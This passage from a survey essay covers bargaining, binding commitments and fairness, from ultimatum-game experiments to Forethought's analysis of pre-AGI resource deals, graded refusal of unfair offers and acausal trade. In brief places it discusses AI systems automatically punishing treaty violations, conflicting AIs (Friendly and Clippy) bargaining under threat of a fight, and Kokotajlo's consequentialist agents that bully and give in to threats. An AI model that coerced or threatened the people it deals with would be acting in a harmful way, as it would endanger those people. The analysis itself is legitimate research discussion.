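- m(c) is the money she would get if they made no deal.

A binding contract removes the temptation, so γ(t) drops out.

Suppose Ann can either end a game at once, in which case she and Ben get $5 each, or let Ben divide $30 between them. They consider agreeing that she will let him divide the money and he will give her half. Ben could gain $15 by cheating. If resisting temptation is as bad for him as losing 80 cents for every dollar he could gain, the deal is worth only $15 − $12 = $3 to him, less than the $5 he would get if Ann ended the game. But he would accept a deal that gave him $17, because he would get more money and have less to gain by cheating.

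Now suppose that Ann gets $10 and Ben gets nothing if she ends the game. Ben would accept an even split, since $3 is better than nothing. But if temptation costs him $2 per dollar, he needs more than $20, which would leave Ann with less than the $10 she gets by ending the game. No informal deal is possible, although both would be better off with a binding contract for $15 each. Ben would therefore benefit from being able to bind himself, even though he is perfectly honest.

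Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model with 308 students at the University of Arizona, each of whom played one of these two games once. Some pairs could make informal agreements, some could make binding ones, and some could not negotiate. All 51 pairs in the informal versions reached an agreement, usually for an even split. When ending the game would give each player $5, eight of the 26 pairs that agreed on a division gave the student in Ben's position more than half. No pair did so when ending it would leave him with nothing. The model predicts this difference, but four of 25 pairs with binding contracts also gave him more than half in the $5 version, so temptation may explain only part of it.

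Among the students who could gain by cheating, 74 percent kept exactly to their agreement in one version and 64 percent in the other. Some of the rest took only a little extra. Five kept the whole $30, and all five had agreed to an even split, as had most of the honest students. This is a problem for Gauthier, because their partners couldn't have told from the terms that these five would cheat.

Average earnings in the version where ending the game gave $10 and nothing show how much the agreements achieved:

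| | Ann's position | Ben's position | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No negotiation | $10.19 | $12.88 | $23.08 |
| Informal agreement | $13.00 | $16.17 | $29.17 |
| Binding contract | $14.83 | $15.17 | $30.00 |

Both sides did better with an informal agreement than with none. Informal agreements raised the players' combined payoff by almost nine tenths as much as binding contracts did, mainly because far more students in Ann's position trusted their partner. Those students would still have preferred a contract, which protected them against the minority who cheated. When ending the game gave both players $5, there was less to gain from an agreement, because 92 percent of the students in Ann's position trusted their partner even without negotiating.

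### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

In these experiments, people could seldom gain more than $15 by breaking their word. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers agreements with far more at stake in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The paper is about agreements made before a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly speed up its own development. It points out that some deals will be impossible after such a period, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. This is a problem for the common view that society should put off its most lasting decisions until then, when it will know more.

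The paper discusses uncertainty about who will control future resources, how plentiful they will be, and which moral views are correct.

The main example of uncertainty about control is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each believes it has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a country, so it measures utility by the base-10 logarithm. The gamble is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share equally would give each country 5,000 units.

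If p is the probability that the United States would win, the surplus from a deal is

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

This is what remains after each country gets just enough to make it indifferent between the deal and the gamble.

| Chance that the United States would win | Surplus |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, but a year from now one country will have a 90 percent chance of winning. The surplus will fall to 6,016 whichever country it is. Forethought shows that under these assumptions the expected surplus never rises with waiting, even if one country is already ahead. The leading country may want to hold out for better terms, but because delay shrinks the surplus, the other can offer it more now without ending up worse off than if they waited.

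The deal depends on the countries' attitude to risk. If they simply wanted as many units as possible, the gamble would be worth slightly more than 5,000 to each, and they would gain nothing by sharing. Agreement about the odds matters less. If each country put its own chance at 90 percent, it would want at least 3,981 units, and they could still make a deal. At 95 percent, each would want at least 6,310, and there would not be enough units for both.

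People who don't know how plentiful resources will be can insure each other. Suppose that Annie and Bob will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability, and that only Bob dislikes risk. He promises her 30 units if resources are plentiful, and she promises him 8 if they are scarce. Her expected holding rises from 55 to 66. His falls from 55 to 44, but by Forethought's measure of his utility, his prospects improve from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to a guaranteed 35.5.

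People could also trade on moral uncertainty. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case each unit of resources could do 100 times as much good. She and Ben will have 50 units each. Suppose he promises her all of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. The good she expects to do nearly doubles, and he gains slightly. They would need to agree on who decides whether the theory is correct. Forethought suggests an AI system that both trust, but they would still have to negotiate which system to use and how to word the question.

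### Who would enforce the deals?

Individuals can ask courts to enforce a deal, but many of these deals involve wealth that people don't yet have, and in most common-law countries a person generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Rival powers have no court above them. Once one is confident it could take everything, it has a strong reason to break the deal, and damage to its reputation would hardly matter if it came to dominate everyone else.

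On Forethought's own measure of utility, the temptation is smaller than it looks. Half of the resources is worth 3.7 to a country and all of them are worth 4. If a failed attempt to take everything would leave it with only 1 unit, worth 0, the attempt pays only if the country is more than 92 percent sure of success. To protect an equal split, then, the two countries only have to keep each other in some doubt. Forethought discusses several ways to do so:

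- The countries could grow in step and respond to small violations before either gains a decisive lead. They would have to be able to observe each other's capabilities, and one of them might develop the crucial technology in secret.
- Each could hand some decisions to AI systems that would automatically punish a violation by the other country, or even by its own. The other country would need to verify that these systems really worked as described.
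- They could jointly build an enforcer strong enough to deter both, or merge important functions, as members of the European Union have done. In the past, a country would have had every reason to try to capture such an enforcer. Forethought thinks that AI control might make this harder.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. The laboratory results offer limited support. Some people seem willing to give up as much as $15 to keep an agreement, but governments would be deciding whether to give up half of everything, and there might be only one serious violation.

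### Binding oneself too early

Someone who buys insurance and never needs it has lost money but hasn't made a mistake. Forethought is more worried about people who later realize that they reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time. For example, someone might sell a claim to vast resources because he can't imagine wanting them, and later think of many uses for them. Any agent that binds itself to an earlier judgment runs this risk, because it is also bound by the errors in that judgment.

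In the 1990s, the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold the vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Similar mistakes could be even harder to recover from if AI leaves people unable to earn much by working.

Forethought suggests several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand a deal before making it. Society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps at 10 percent, or restrict how people use the resources they win. An arbitrator, possibly a future AI system, could cancel deals that were clearly unwise from the start.

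The power to cancel deals is hard to combine with binding commitment. Whoever loses from a deal has a reason to call it a mistake, and a lenient arbitrator would in effect give losers the right to reopen the bargain that Binmore describes. A cap avoids the need to judge whether a deal was wise, but it limits good deals as much as bad ones. Forethought therefore favors allowing the most promising and robust deals first and adding others gradually.

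Most of these guardrails also require an authority above the parties, which two great powers don't have. They could instead sign a treaty that covers only some resources or lasts only for a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one power has pulled ahead by the time a fixed-term treaty expires, it can demand better terms, so both may race to get ahead before then.

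## Fairness as a policy of refusing unfair offers

People can also protect their share without an agreement if others know that they refuse bad deals. In the ultimatum game, the responder gains nothing by refusing $1 out of $10 once the proposer has offered it. But if the proposer knows beforehand that the responder refuses anything below $5, she has no reason to offer $1.

In *Fairness and commitment*, Skyrms (2014) says the proposer has an advantage because she moves only once and can't revise her demand. A responder who committed first would have that advantage instead, like the people in Schelling's story who can make firm offers. Skyrms compares such a commitment to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which answers any attack by destroying all human life. Its builders made it impossible to switch off because they knew they would want to do so after an attack. But it deterred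 nobody because they kept it secret.

A sense of fairness could serve the same purpose. A responder who would rather have nothing than take $1 while the proposer keeps $9 will refuse without any machine or contract forcing him to, and won't want to change his mind.

### What people refuse

In Western industrialized countries, responders refuse about half of all offers below 20 percent and accept nearly all offers between 40 and 50 percent, according to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (2025). Proposers offer about 40 percent on average. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page that sets out Yudkowsky's ideas about the game, gives more detailed figures from one experiment:

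| Offer out of $10 | Responders who accept | Proposer's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

Against these responders, a proposer who cares only about money should offer half. But about 92 percent of responders who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4, so a proposer would earn $5.52 on average by offering them $4 and only $4.95 by offering them $5.

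One explanation for refusals is that people dislike unequal outcomes. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, point to two findings that don't fit this explanation. Responders refuse the same unequal split less often when a computer chose it, and when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. In both cases the proposer could not have offered more, so a policy of refusing could not have improved the offer.

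Refusing unfair offers also doesn't seem to be part of a general concern for others. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), Yamagishi and colleagues found no correlation between people's tendency to refuse such offers and their cooperation or generosity in other games. This is a problem for Gintis's view that people cooperate and punish out of a single disposition, but it is less surprising if refusals serve to protect one's own share.

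### Anger as a commitment

Building on Schelling, the economist Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that emotions such as anger and guilt work as commitments. These emotions make people act against their interests at the time, but others treat people better when they expect them to act this way. Akdeniz and van Veelen apply the idea to the ultimatum game. Refusing an offer always loses the responder money, but a responder who is expected to refuse unfair offers can get better ones.

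*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) tested whether anger drives people to refuse unfair offers. Proposers chose between an even split and an 80:20 split in their own favor. In half the games, a refusal left both players with nothing. In the other half, known as impunity games, the proposer kept her share even if the responder refused his. Only the responder knew which game they were playing, so proposers couldn't adjust their offers to it.

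Responders refused 33.3 percent of the unequal offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. Sensors on some responders' faces showed that unfair offers could make them frown, but frowning didn't predict refusal. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse because they want to punish the proposer or restore equality, and that anger doesn't override their judgment. Some earlier experiments had found similar refusal rates in both games, so the question is still open.

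These results count against the view that anger makes people refuse whatever the consequences, but they don't refute the broader idea that a taste for refusing works as a commitment. A refusal that costs the proposer nothing can't deter her, so a disposition that exists to deter low offers has no use in the impunity game. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe the commitment as a preference for walking away with nothing, provided the proposer gets nothing too. Someone with that preference would behave much as most of these responders did.

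### How such a disposition could evolve

If proposers never know anything about the responder they face, evolution should favor responders who accept everything. Some researchers have tried to explain refusals as mistakes that evolution is slow to remove. Suppose a proposer offers 1 euro out of 10 to a responder who refuses it but would have accepted 2. The proposer loses the 8 euros she could have kept by offering 2, while the responder loses only the 1 euro he refused. Evolution removes larger mistakes faster, so proposers become more generous while some responders go on refusing.

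*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) reexamines two models of this kind. In one, 100 individuals play against each other, and a mutant's minimum acceptable offer is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the whole sum. Mutants therefore insist on half on average, which raises the population's average minimum however strongly selection works against it. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited mutations to changes of at most a tenth of the sum, average offers fell substantially.

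They also show that such models predict the wrong pattern. If refusing never brings any benefit, zero should be the most common minimum, and higher minimums should be increasingly rare. But in pooled data from eight experiments, more people set a minimum between 25 and 50 percent than below 25 percent.

Refusing unfair offers can benefit responders if proposers sometimes know whom they are dealing with. In Martin Nowak and colleagues' 2000 model, proposers may learn what a responder has accepted before, and they offer less to those who have accepted low offers. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's version, proposers have a fixed chance of seeing the lowest offer a responder will accept. When that chance is higher, responders evolve higher minimums, and proposers make better offers even to responders they know nothing about.

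Insisting on a fair split can benefit a responder even if proposers only occasionally recognize that he will refuse less. Suppose proposers dividing $10 offer $5 to responders they recognize as insisting on it and $1 to everyone else. A responder who insists on $5 gets it when proposers recognize him and nothing otherwise, while one who accepts anything always gets $1. Insisting is therefore better on average if proposers recognize him more than one time in five. Once more than four ninths of responders insist on $5, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better to offer everyone $5. Responders who would have accepted $1 then get $5 too, because enough others insist on it.

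The model takes the chance of recognition as given, although a responder who only looked stubborn would do better than one who really was. Binmore raised a similar doubt about Gauthier's constrained maximizers. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which people could predict with some success who would refuse, but they mostly set aside how honest signals survive. Kim and Lee (2023), in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, found that fairness could evolve in a related bargaining game, but that even slight uncertainty about the opponent's type could undo the result.

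The model also doesn't explain why people should insist on half. If proposers always saw the responder's minimum, responders could demand nearly everything. Akdeniz and van Veelen suspect that proposers find it easier to commit than responders do, which would explain why this doesn't happen.

### Refusing some of the time

A policy of refusing everything below $5 is fragile, because if the proposer believes that $4.99 is fair, both get nothing. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair offer some of the time, but rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

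Suppose the responder considers $5 each a fair split of $10, and the proposer demands $6 for herself. He accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. She expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so she would have done better to ask for $5. He expects about 5/6 × $4 = $3.33. About one time in six he refuses and they lose the $10, so the average loss is about $1.67.

In general, let S be the sum, F the share that the responder thinks fair for the proposer, and D the larger share that she demands. He accepts with a probability p slightly below F/D, which gives:

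- proposer: pD, slightly less than F
- responder: p(S − D), or about F(S − D)/D
- waste: (1 − p)S, or about S(D − F)/D

| She demands | He accepts | She expects | He expects | Waste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | always | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | just under 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | just under 63% | just under $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
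| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Yudkowsky raises F/D to the power 1.01 so that the proposer loses slightly more with each further dollar she demands. She then expects about $4.99 from demanding $6 and $4.97 from demanding $9.

If the proposer knows the responder's policy and wants as much money as possible, the responder gets $5 with either graded or strict refusal, but only $1 if he always accepts (assuming whole-dollar offers). If she demands $6 whatever his policy is, he gets $4 by always accepting, $3.33 with graded refusal and nothing with strict refusal. So graded refusal does better than strict refusal against a proposer who is stubborn or honestly mistaken. If some proposers respond to his policy and the rest always demand $6, graded refusal is better than always accepting unless more than six in seven proposers always demand $6.

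A proposer can apply the same rule to a responder who refuses anything below $9. If she gives in, he learns that being stubborn gets him more. If she never does, both always get nothing. She can instead offer him $9 slightly less than five ninths of the time and a smaller amount otherwise, so that he gets less than $5 on average.

Graded refusal makes greed only slightly unprofitable, so a few people who accept anything can make it profitable again. Strict refusal largely avoids this weakness. With Yudkowsky's exponent, a proposer who can't tell responders apart gains by demanding $9 from all of them if just one in a hundred always accepts. If all the others refused strictly, more than five in nine responders would have to accept anything before demanding $9 became profitable.

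Graded refusers can compensate for responders who accept everything by refusing more often themselves. If a tenth of responders accept everything, the rest can deter a demand for $9 by accepting it less than 51 percent of the time, instead of less than 56 percent. If half accept everything, the rest must accept it less than 11 percent of the time, which is close to strict refusal. Arbital suggests that this may explain why people refuse more often than the rule requires. For example, they accept an offer of $3 only 45 percent of the time, while the rule would allow 71 percent.

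The responder also has to know how much the proposer stands to gain. Suppose a fair deal would give each party a gain of $10, and the proposer demands a deal that gives her $15. The responder should accept it less than two thirds of the time. But if she persuades him that her gain would be only $12, he will accept up to five times in six, and her expected gain will be up to $12.50.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in a comment on *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022), a post that recommends the rule. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that every method that wastes nothing also gives people a reason to lie about what they want, apart from unattractive ones such as choosing a dictator by lottery. He thinks the problem is manageable when money is a good measure of what each side gains.

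### Giving in to threats some of the time

Mikhail Samin has proposed the same approach to threats. His example is a game of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each loses 100. Samin considers it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an expected payoff of (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

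Now suppose one driver commits to going straight. Samin's advice is to swerve 97 percent of the time. The threatener then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 she could have had by agreeing to the coin toss. More generally, if d is what the threatener gets when the other side refuses, the probability of giving in must be below

(F − d)/(D − d)

which is 102/105, or about 97.1 percent, in this case. In the ultimatum game d is zero, so the formula becomes F/D.

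The threatened driver expects −3.97, compared with −100 for never swerving and −1 for always swerving. When someone actually threatens him, he does worse than a driver who always swerves, so he benefits only if his policy prevents enough threats. If potential threateners either respond to his policy by agreeing to the coin toss or go straight regardless, the policy is better than always swerving only if fewer than about half go straight.

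The formula gives very different advice about blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100, and making the threat costs him $5. His fair gain is nothing, so the victim should pay less than 5 percent of the time. If a threatener loses little when the victim refuses, even a small chance of success makes the threat worthwhile, so the victim should almost never give in. Samin advises always refusing when the victim doesn't know what the threatener stands to gain or lose.

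It also matters whether somebody is behind the threat. Samin would treat a stone with a threat written on it like any other threatener, because someone might have put it there to profit from the threat. Arbital makes an exception for nature, because if a field yields less grain than its owner thinks fair, leaving the grain to rot won't improve the next harvest. But if a robot insists on $9, its maker may have designed it to exploit people who accept unfair splits from simple machines.

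Refusing an unfair offer looks like a threat in Schelling's sense too, because a responder who cares only about money would rather accept. The LessWrong post *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game?* (2026) points out that many people on the forum recommend refusing unfair offers but also say nobody should give in to threats. If both pieces of advice were right, a proposer should ignore the responder's refusals.

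One commenter suggests that a threat is a departure from some default action, but adds that nobody may have found a satisfactory definition of that default. Another proposes that insisting on $9 is a threat while insisting on half is not, because only the person insisting on $9 is trying to get more than their share. This resolves the contradiction only for people who already agree on what is fair. A third commenter doubts that the numbers in a game could ever determine what is fair. If Alice and Bob divide some apples, Bob may say that he deserves more because he is hungrier, or simply declare that each apple is worth twice as much to him.

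### When both sides are sincere

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considers two parties who honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose you think each of you should get 12, but the other party thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13. If you accept its terms, others will have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them. If you both insist on your own terms, you each get 8. Yudkowsky proposes accepting something like 10 for you and 11 for the other party. Each of you then gets less than you would have under the other's idea of fairness, so neither gains from holding a different one.

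To reach such a compromise, each side lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides and less fair to the side that made the list. For example, a list might start with 100 each, followed by 98 for the side that made it and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two sides go down their lists until they find an outcome both can accept.

Graded refusal can achieve something similar in the ultimatum game. Suppose Ann, the proposer, thinks she deserves $6, while Ben thinks they should get $5 each. Ben accepts her demand for $6 about five times in six, so that she expects no more than $5 from making it. Ann doesn't want to reward inflated claims either, so she must keep Ben's expected payoff from exceeding the $4 she thinks he deserves. She can do this by offering him $5 two times in five and $4 otherwise. He then expects about 0.4 × $5 + 0.6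 × $3.33 = $4, she expects about $5, and they lose about $1 on average to refusals.

If two players claim $6 and $5 of a $10 sum, each gets roughly what the other thinks they deserve, and they waste the $1 by which their claims exceed the total. Shlomi points out that two users of the rule can always reach such a result by randomizing, provided that each one's idea of a fair outcome gives both of them something. Small disagreements therefore waste little, but if each player thought they deserved $8, they would waste $6.

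The mathematician Stuart Armstrong proposed this outcome directly in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Each party gets the share that the other considers fair for it. In Yudkowsky's example, you would get 11 and the other party 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Neither party can gain by inflating its claim, because its share depends only on what the other considers fair.

But neither party loses by exaggerating their own claim either. If Ann raises her claim from $6 to $8, Ben's expected share falls from $4 to $2 and hers stays at $5. Another commenter objects that she could then hurt him without losing anything herself, out of spite or by accident, or threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by slightly reducing the expected share of anyone who exaggerates. This wastes more, but people who trust each other can keep the additional waste very small.

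### Revising one's standard

If other people keep rejecting Ben's terms, he may wonder whether his idea of fairness is wrong. In the serial novel in which Yudkowsky popularized the rule, children learn it by dividing sweets. They keep playing until they agree on what is fair and reject fewer offers.

The case for revising is strongest when deals are complicated. Two people dividing $10 can easily see that half is a natural answer. When partners in a business have contributed different skills, hours and risks, their honest estimates of a fair split may be far apart. If they never revise them, graded refusal could waste nearly as much as never giving in.

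Revising is dangerous, however, if a person does it only because others insist. Suppose Ann and Ben compromise, and both now think $5.50 is a fair share for her. They waste nothing, and each expects 50 cents more than before. But if Ann believed all along that $5 was fair and only claimed to deserve $6, she has gained 50 cents by lying. If she had expected Ben to compromise, she would have had a reason to claim $8.

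In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2013 post, one commenter argues that anyone who adjusts their standard to other people's is easy to exploit. Another replies that this is true only of some adjustments. For example, the children in the novel sometimes have to do unequal amounts of work for their sweets, and learning that a task was harder for another child than it looked is a reason to revise that doesn't depend on how stubborn the other child is. Defenders of the rule think adults dealing with strangers should be more cautious, and should never move toward a standard that favors one side without such a reason.

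Any rejection could come from someone who knows something Ben doesn't, or from someone who hopes he will think so. He can reduce the risk of being misled by relying on the opinions of people who have nothing to gain from his answer.

### Is the rule a commitment made first?

Defenders of graded refusal present it as a way to avoid a contest over who commits first. A commenter on Udell's post objects that the policy "just tries to win" that contest. If the other side has already committed to an unfair split, the responder's own commitment only prevents a deal that would have benefited both.

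The objection is right in one respect. Suppose the responder rolls a die to decide whether to accept $4, and the result means he must refuse. He would now rather take the money or roll again. To follow the rule, he needs a binding commitment, a preference for fairness or a decision theory on which sticking to his policy is rational. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried this. Before his annual review, he told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the highest rating, but that the probability would be 90 percent after an average rating and 70 percent after a below-average one. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. A commenter warned that in most workplaces this would permanently damage trust.

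The arithmetic also works for any standard of fairness. A responder who thinks proposers deserve only $2 can accept a demand of D dollars with a probability just under 2/D. Proposers who know this will offer him $8. The same commenter asks why anyone who can influence offers this way would settle for half.

Shlomi answers that a responder who reasons his way to $8 should expect similar people to do the same as proposers. They would each demand $8 and end up with about $2. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* makes a related argument about choosing one policy for both roles. If everyone offers half and refuses less, everyone gets $50 out of $100 in either role, but nobody gets anything if everyone is greedy in both.

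This rules out incompatible demands but not unfair ones. If everyone offered one cent and accepted one cent, a person who played each role equally often would also average $50. The even split is special mainly because people are likely to think of it independently and it doesn't depend on who has which role. That may be enough for two people dividing cash, but a symmetrical answer is harder to find when their contributions and needs differ.

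DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues more generally that graded refusal fully solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or if the other side chooses its policy in response. He sees no good reason to be confident of either. People who use graded refusal don't adapt to others' demands, because adapting would make them exploitable. Others may reason in the same way, decide that many people will give in to a firm demand, and commit to one without considering the refuser's policy.

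Samin answers that the timing of the other side's commitment makes no difference. The responder accepts a demand for $6 with the same probability whether the proposer made it a minute ago or committed to it years before, so committing early gains her nothing from him. This is correct, but it may still gain her something from other people, and he then bears part of the loss. DiGiovanni agrees that extreme demands will probably be uncommon, since more agents will accept fair ones. He doubts only that they will be rare enough to ignore when a conflict would be catastrophic.

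He finds a similar gap in the descending-list procedure. He imagines two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy, whose goals conflict. Clippy expects Friendly to back down if the alternative is a fight. If both agree to use the lists, a disagreement will no longer lead to a fight, so Friendly can demand more without risking one. Clippy therefore refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have without the procedure, but Clippy would need a way to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose.

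## Acausal bargaining and the race to commit first

Friendly and Clippy could exchange proposals, but agents in acausal bargaining can't make offers, check promises or punish a breach. Each has to work out which terms the other would keep, then keep its own side without seeing what the other does. LessWrong's *acausal trade* describes two agents who both benefit because each predicts what the other wants and does it, perhaps without any direct evidence that the other exists. The idea came out of debates about how two people who can't communicate might cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

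### How a deal could work

Suppose Ann and Ben live in galaxies so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Ann likes towers and Ben likes orchards, and neither minds where they are. Planting an orchard would cost Ann 10 and be worth 30 to Ben, and Ben could build a tower on the same terms. If both do so, each gains 20. They could get there as follows:

1. Ann forms a model of Ben. She may reason from general facts about how minds develop, or simulate civilizations like his on a large computer.
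2. From the model, she works out what Ben values and what she could supply cheaply.
3. She asks how Ben would treat an agent who decides the way she does. That depends on what he predicts about her, which depends in turn on what he thinks she predicts about him.
4. To stop this from going on forever, she adopts a policy that refers to his policy as a whole, such as "plant if Ben would build for someone with this policy". DupocBot handles the same problem by searching for a proof, but Ann can't read Ben's code and has to rely on her model.
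5. If she concludes that Ben would build, she plants the orchard. Ben goes through the same steps and builds the tower.

Nothing enforces the last step. Ann's orchard doesn't cause Ben to do anything, so causal decision theory tells her to save herself the expense. Even a binding commitment would be useless by that theory, because Ben could never observe it. An evidential decision theorist plants the orchard if her doing so would be good enough news about Ben:

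30 × [P(Ben builds, given that Ann plants) − P(Ben builds, given that she doesn't)] > 10

The two probabilities must therefore differ by more than one third. If they are 70 and 30 percent, Ann expects 11 from planting and 9 from not planting. If they are 60 and 40 percent, she expects 8 and 12, so there is no deal. An updateless agent, who follows the policy that looked best under her prior, makes a similar calculation about policies.

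The size of the difference is hard to estimate for agents who have never met. DiGiovanni points out that two agents who consult the same decision theory may still reach their decisions in very different ways, so one agent's choice may be weak evidence of the other's. He also uses the Tickle Defense against supposed everyday cases of such correlations, and that argument applies to Ann too. Before she decides, she knows a good deal about her motives and reasoning. If those are what make her resemble Ben, she can already tell what to expect from him, and her final choice may give her almost no further evidence about him.

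### One policy for both roles

The tower and orchard examples each have only one obvious deal, but agents dividing a sum must also settle on the same division without talking. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* considers a proposer and a responder with $100 to share. The responder would like to be bound to refuse anything below $99.99, perhaps by promising to pay a friend $10,000 if she accepts less. The proposer would like to have committed first to never offering that much. If they can't bind themselves, each can only ask which commitments people like them would have wanted to make for both roles.

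A proposer who already knows her role still has a reason to consider the responder's if the two are likely to reason alike. Suppose Ann can offer Ben either $50 or $1 out of $100. With probability s, Ben reasons as she does, so he insists on $50 if she is fair, but on $99 if she is greedy, which leaves her with nothing. Otherwise he accepts any offer. A fair offer always gives her $50, while a greedy one gives her 99(1 − s) dollars on average. The fair offer is better once s is above about 49 percent.

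A commenter on the post objects that an anonymous player who will never meet the same opponent again has no reason to refuse an offer of even one cent. Another replies that if people accepted one cent, everyone would offer one cent. This is a good reason to want people in general to refuse, but it gives an individual a reason to refuse only if other people's choices are correlated with hers.

An updateless responder won't always refuse a low offer. If the proposer is a simple program that offers 5 percent, and nobody designed it with her response in mind, she should take the money. A further comment raises the problem of whose interests the shared reasoning serves. If a single algorithm decides for both players and prefers an 80:20 split in the responder's favor, it will choose that split. The players still need some common standard even if they reason separately.

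### Two veils for agents who can't meet

Choosing a policy before one knows one's role resembles choosing behind a veil of ignorance, which might supply the common standard. Meacham sketches something of this kind in a note near the end of his paper. His cohesive decision theory coordinates one agent's choices at different times, and the note extends it to different agents. A global comprehensive strategy, GCS, assigns a complete strategy to every possible agent. Its value is

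GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

- Each oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective prior, meaning the degrees of belief that anyone should have before seeing any evidence, and cr(oupᵢ) is the agent's credence that it is the right one.
- oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) is the probability which that prior gives to world wⱼ on the supposition that everyone follows the strategy.
- u(wⱼ) is the utility of that world.

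Each agent finds the global strategy with the highest value and carries out her part of it. The rule works well for Eve's advisors, who all want the same thing.

Bargainers want different things, and the utilities in the formula are the agent's own. If Ann and Ben each care only about their own money, each will rank highest a global strategy in which they demand nearly everything and everyone else gives in. If both carry out their own parts, they get nothing. This veil hides the agents' evidence from them but not their values, so it doesn't make them agree on a division. The rule also requires a single correct prior, and Meacham offers it only to people who believe in something like that.

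Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, propose a veil that does hide the parties' identities. They begin with a puzzle about what people owe to later generations, in which the first generation can either consume everything and have no descendants, or save and bring about a second generation that will live much better. People behind the veil choose a principle for this situation. If they believe that their choice will cause the principle to take effect, they can reason that they exist whatever they choose, while the second generation exists only if they choose saving. They conclude that they are the first generation and choose to consume everything.

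Gustafsson and Mogensen suppose instead that the choice causes nothing and is only evidence about which principle governs society. The parties follow evidential decision theory, so they choose the principle whose selection would be the best news. Someone who chooses saving gains evidence that the first generation saved, in which case she may belong to the prosperous second generation. Similarly, people who know that they are all contemporaries gain evidence that their predecessors saved for them by choosing to save for their successors, although they cannot change the past.

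This is close to an acausal bargain between generations. But even people who accept the approach must decide how likely they are to be each person. In one of the paper's cases, the first generation gets 5 if it doesn't save. If it saves, it gets 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and get 13.

| What the parties treat as equally likely | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
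| --- | --- | --- |
| Belonging to either generation, given that it exists | 7 | 5 |
| Occupying any of the three possible positions (the first generation with a successor, the first without one, the second) | 5 | 5 |
| The two results of the chance event, then being anyone who exists in that result | 4 | 5 |

Gustafsson and Mogensen favor the last method. They show that each of the others can recommend a series of choices that leaves the people concerned worse off, however the chance events turn out. In one example, the first generation ends up with 1 or 17 when another plan would have given it 2 or 18. But agents who disagree about these methods would reach different terms even if they had the same evidence and the same concern for themselves.

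The approach also assumes that every generation complies with the chosen principle. This is a reasonable idealization in a theory of perfect justice, but for agents in distant galaxies, compliance is exactly what is in doubt. These agents also know who they are, so a well-placed agent has a selfish reason to go behind the veil only if her doing so is evidence that others, whose help she wants, do the same.

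### Why it can pay to commit before thinking

So far, better predictions have made deals easier, but Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *The Commitment Races problem* how they can also do harm. He describes agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences, even when somebody's past malice produced the options they now face. They are bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

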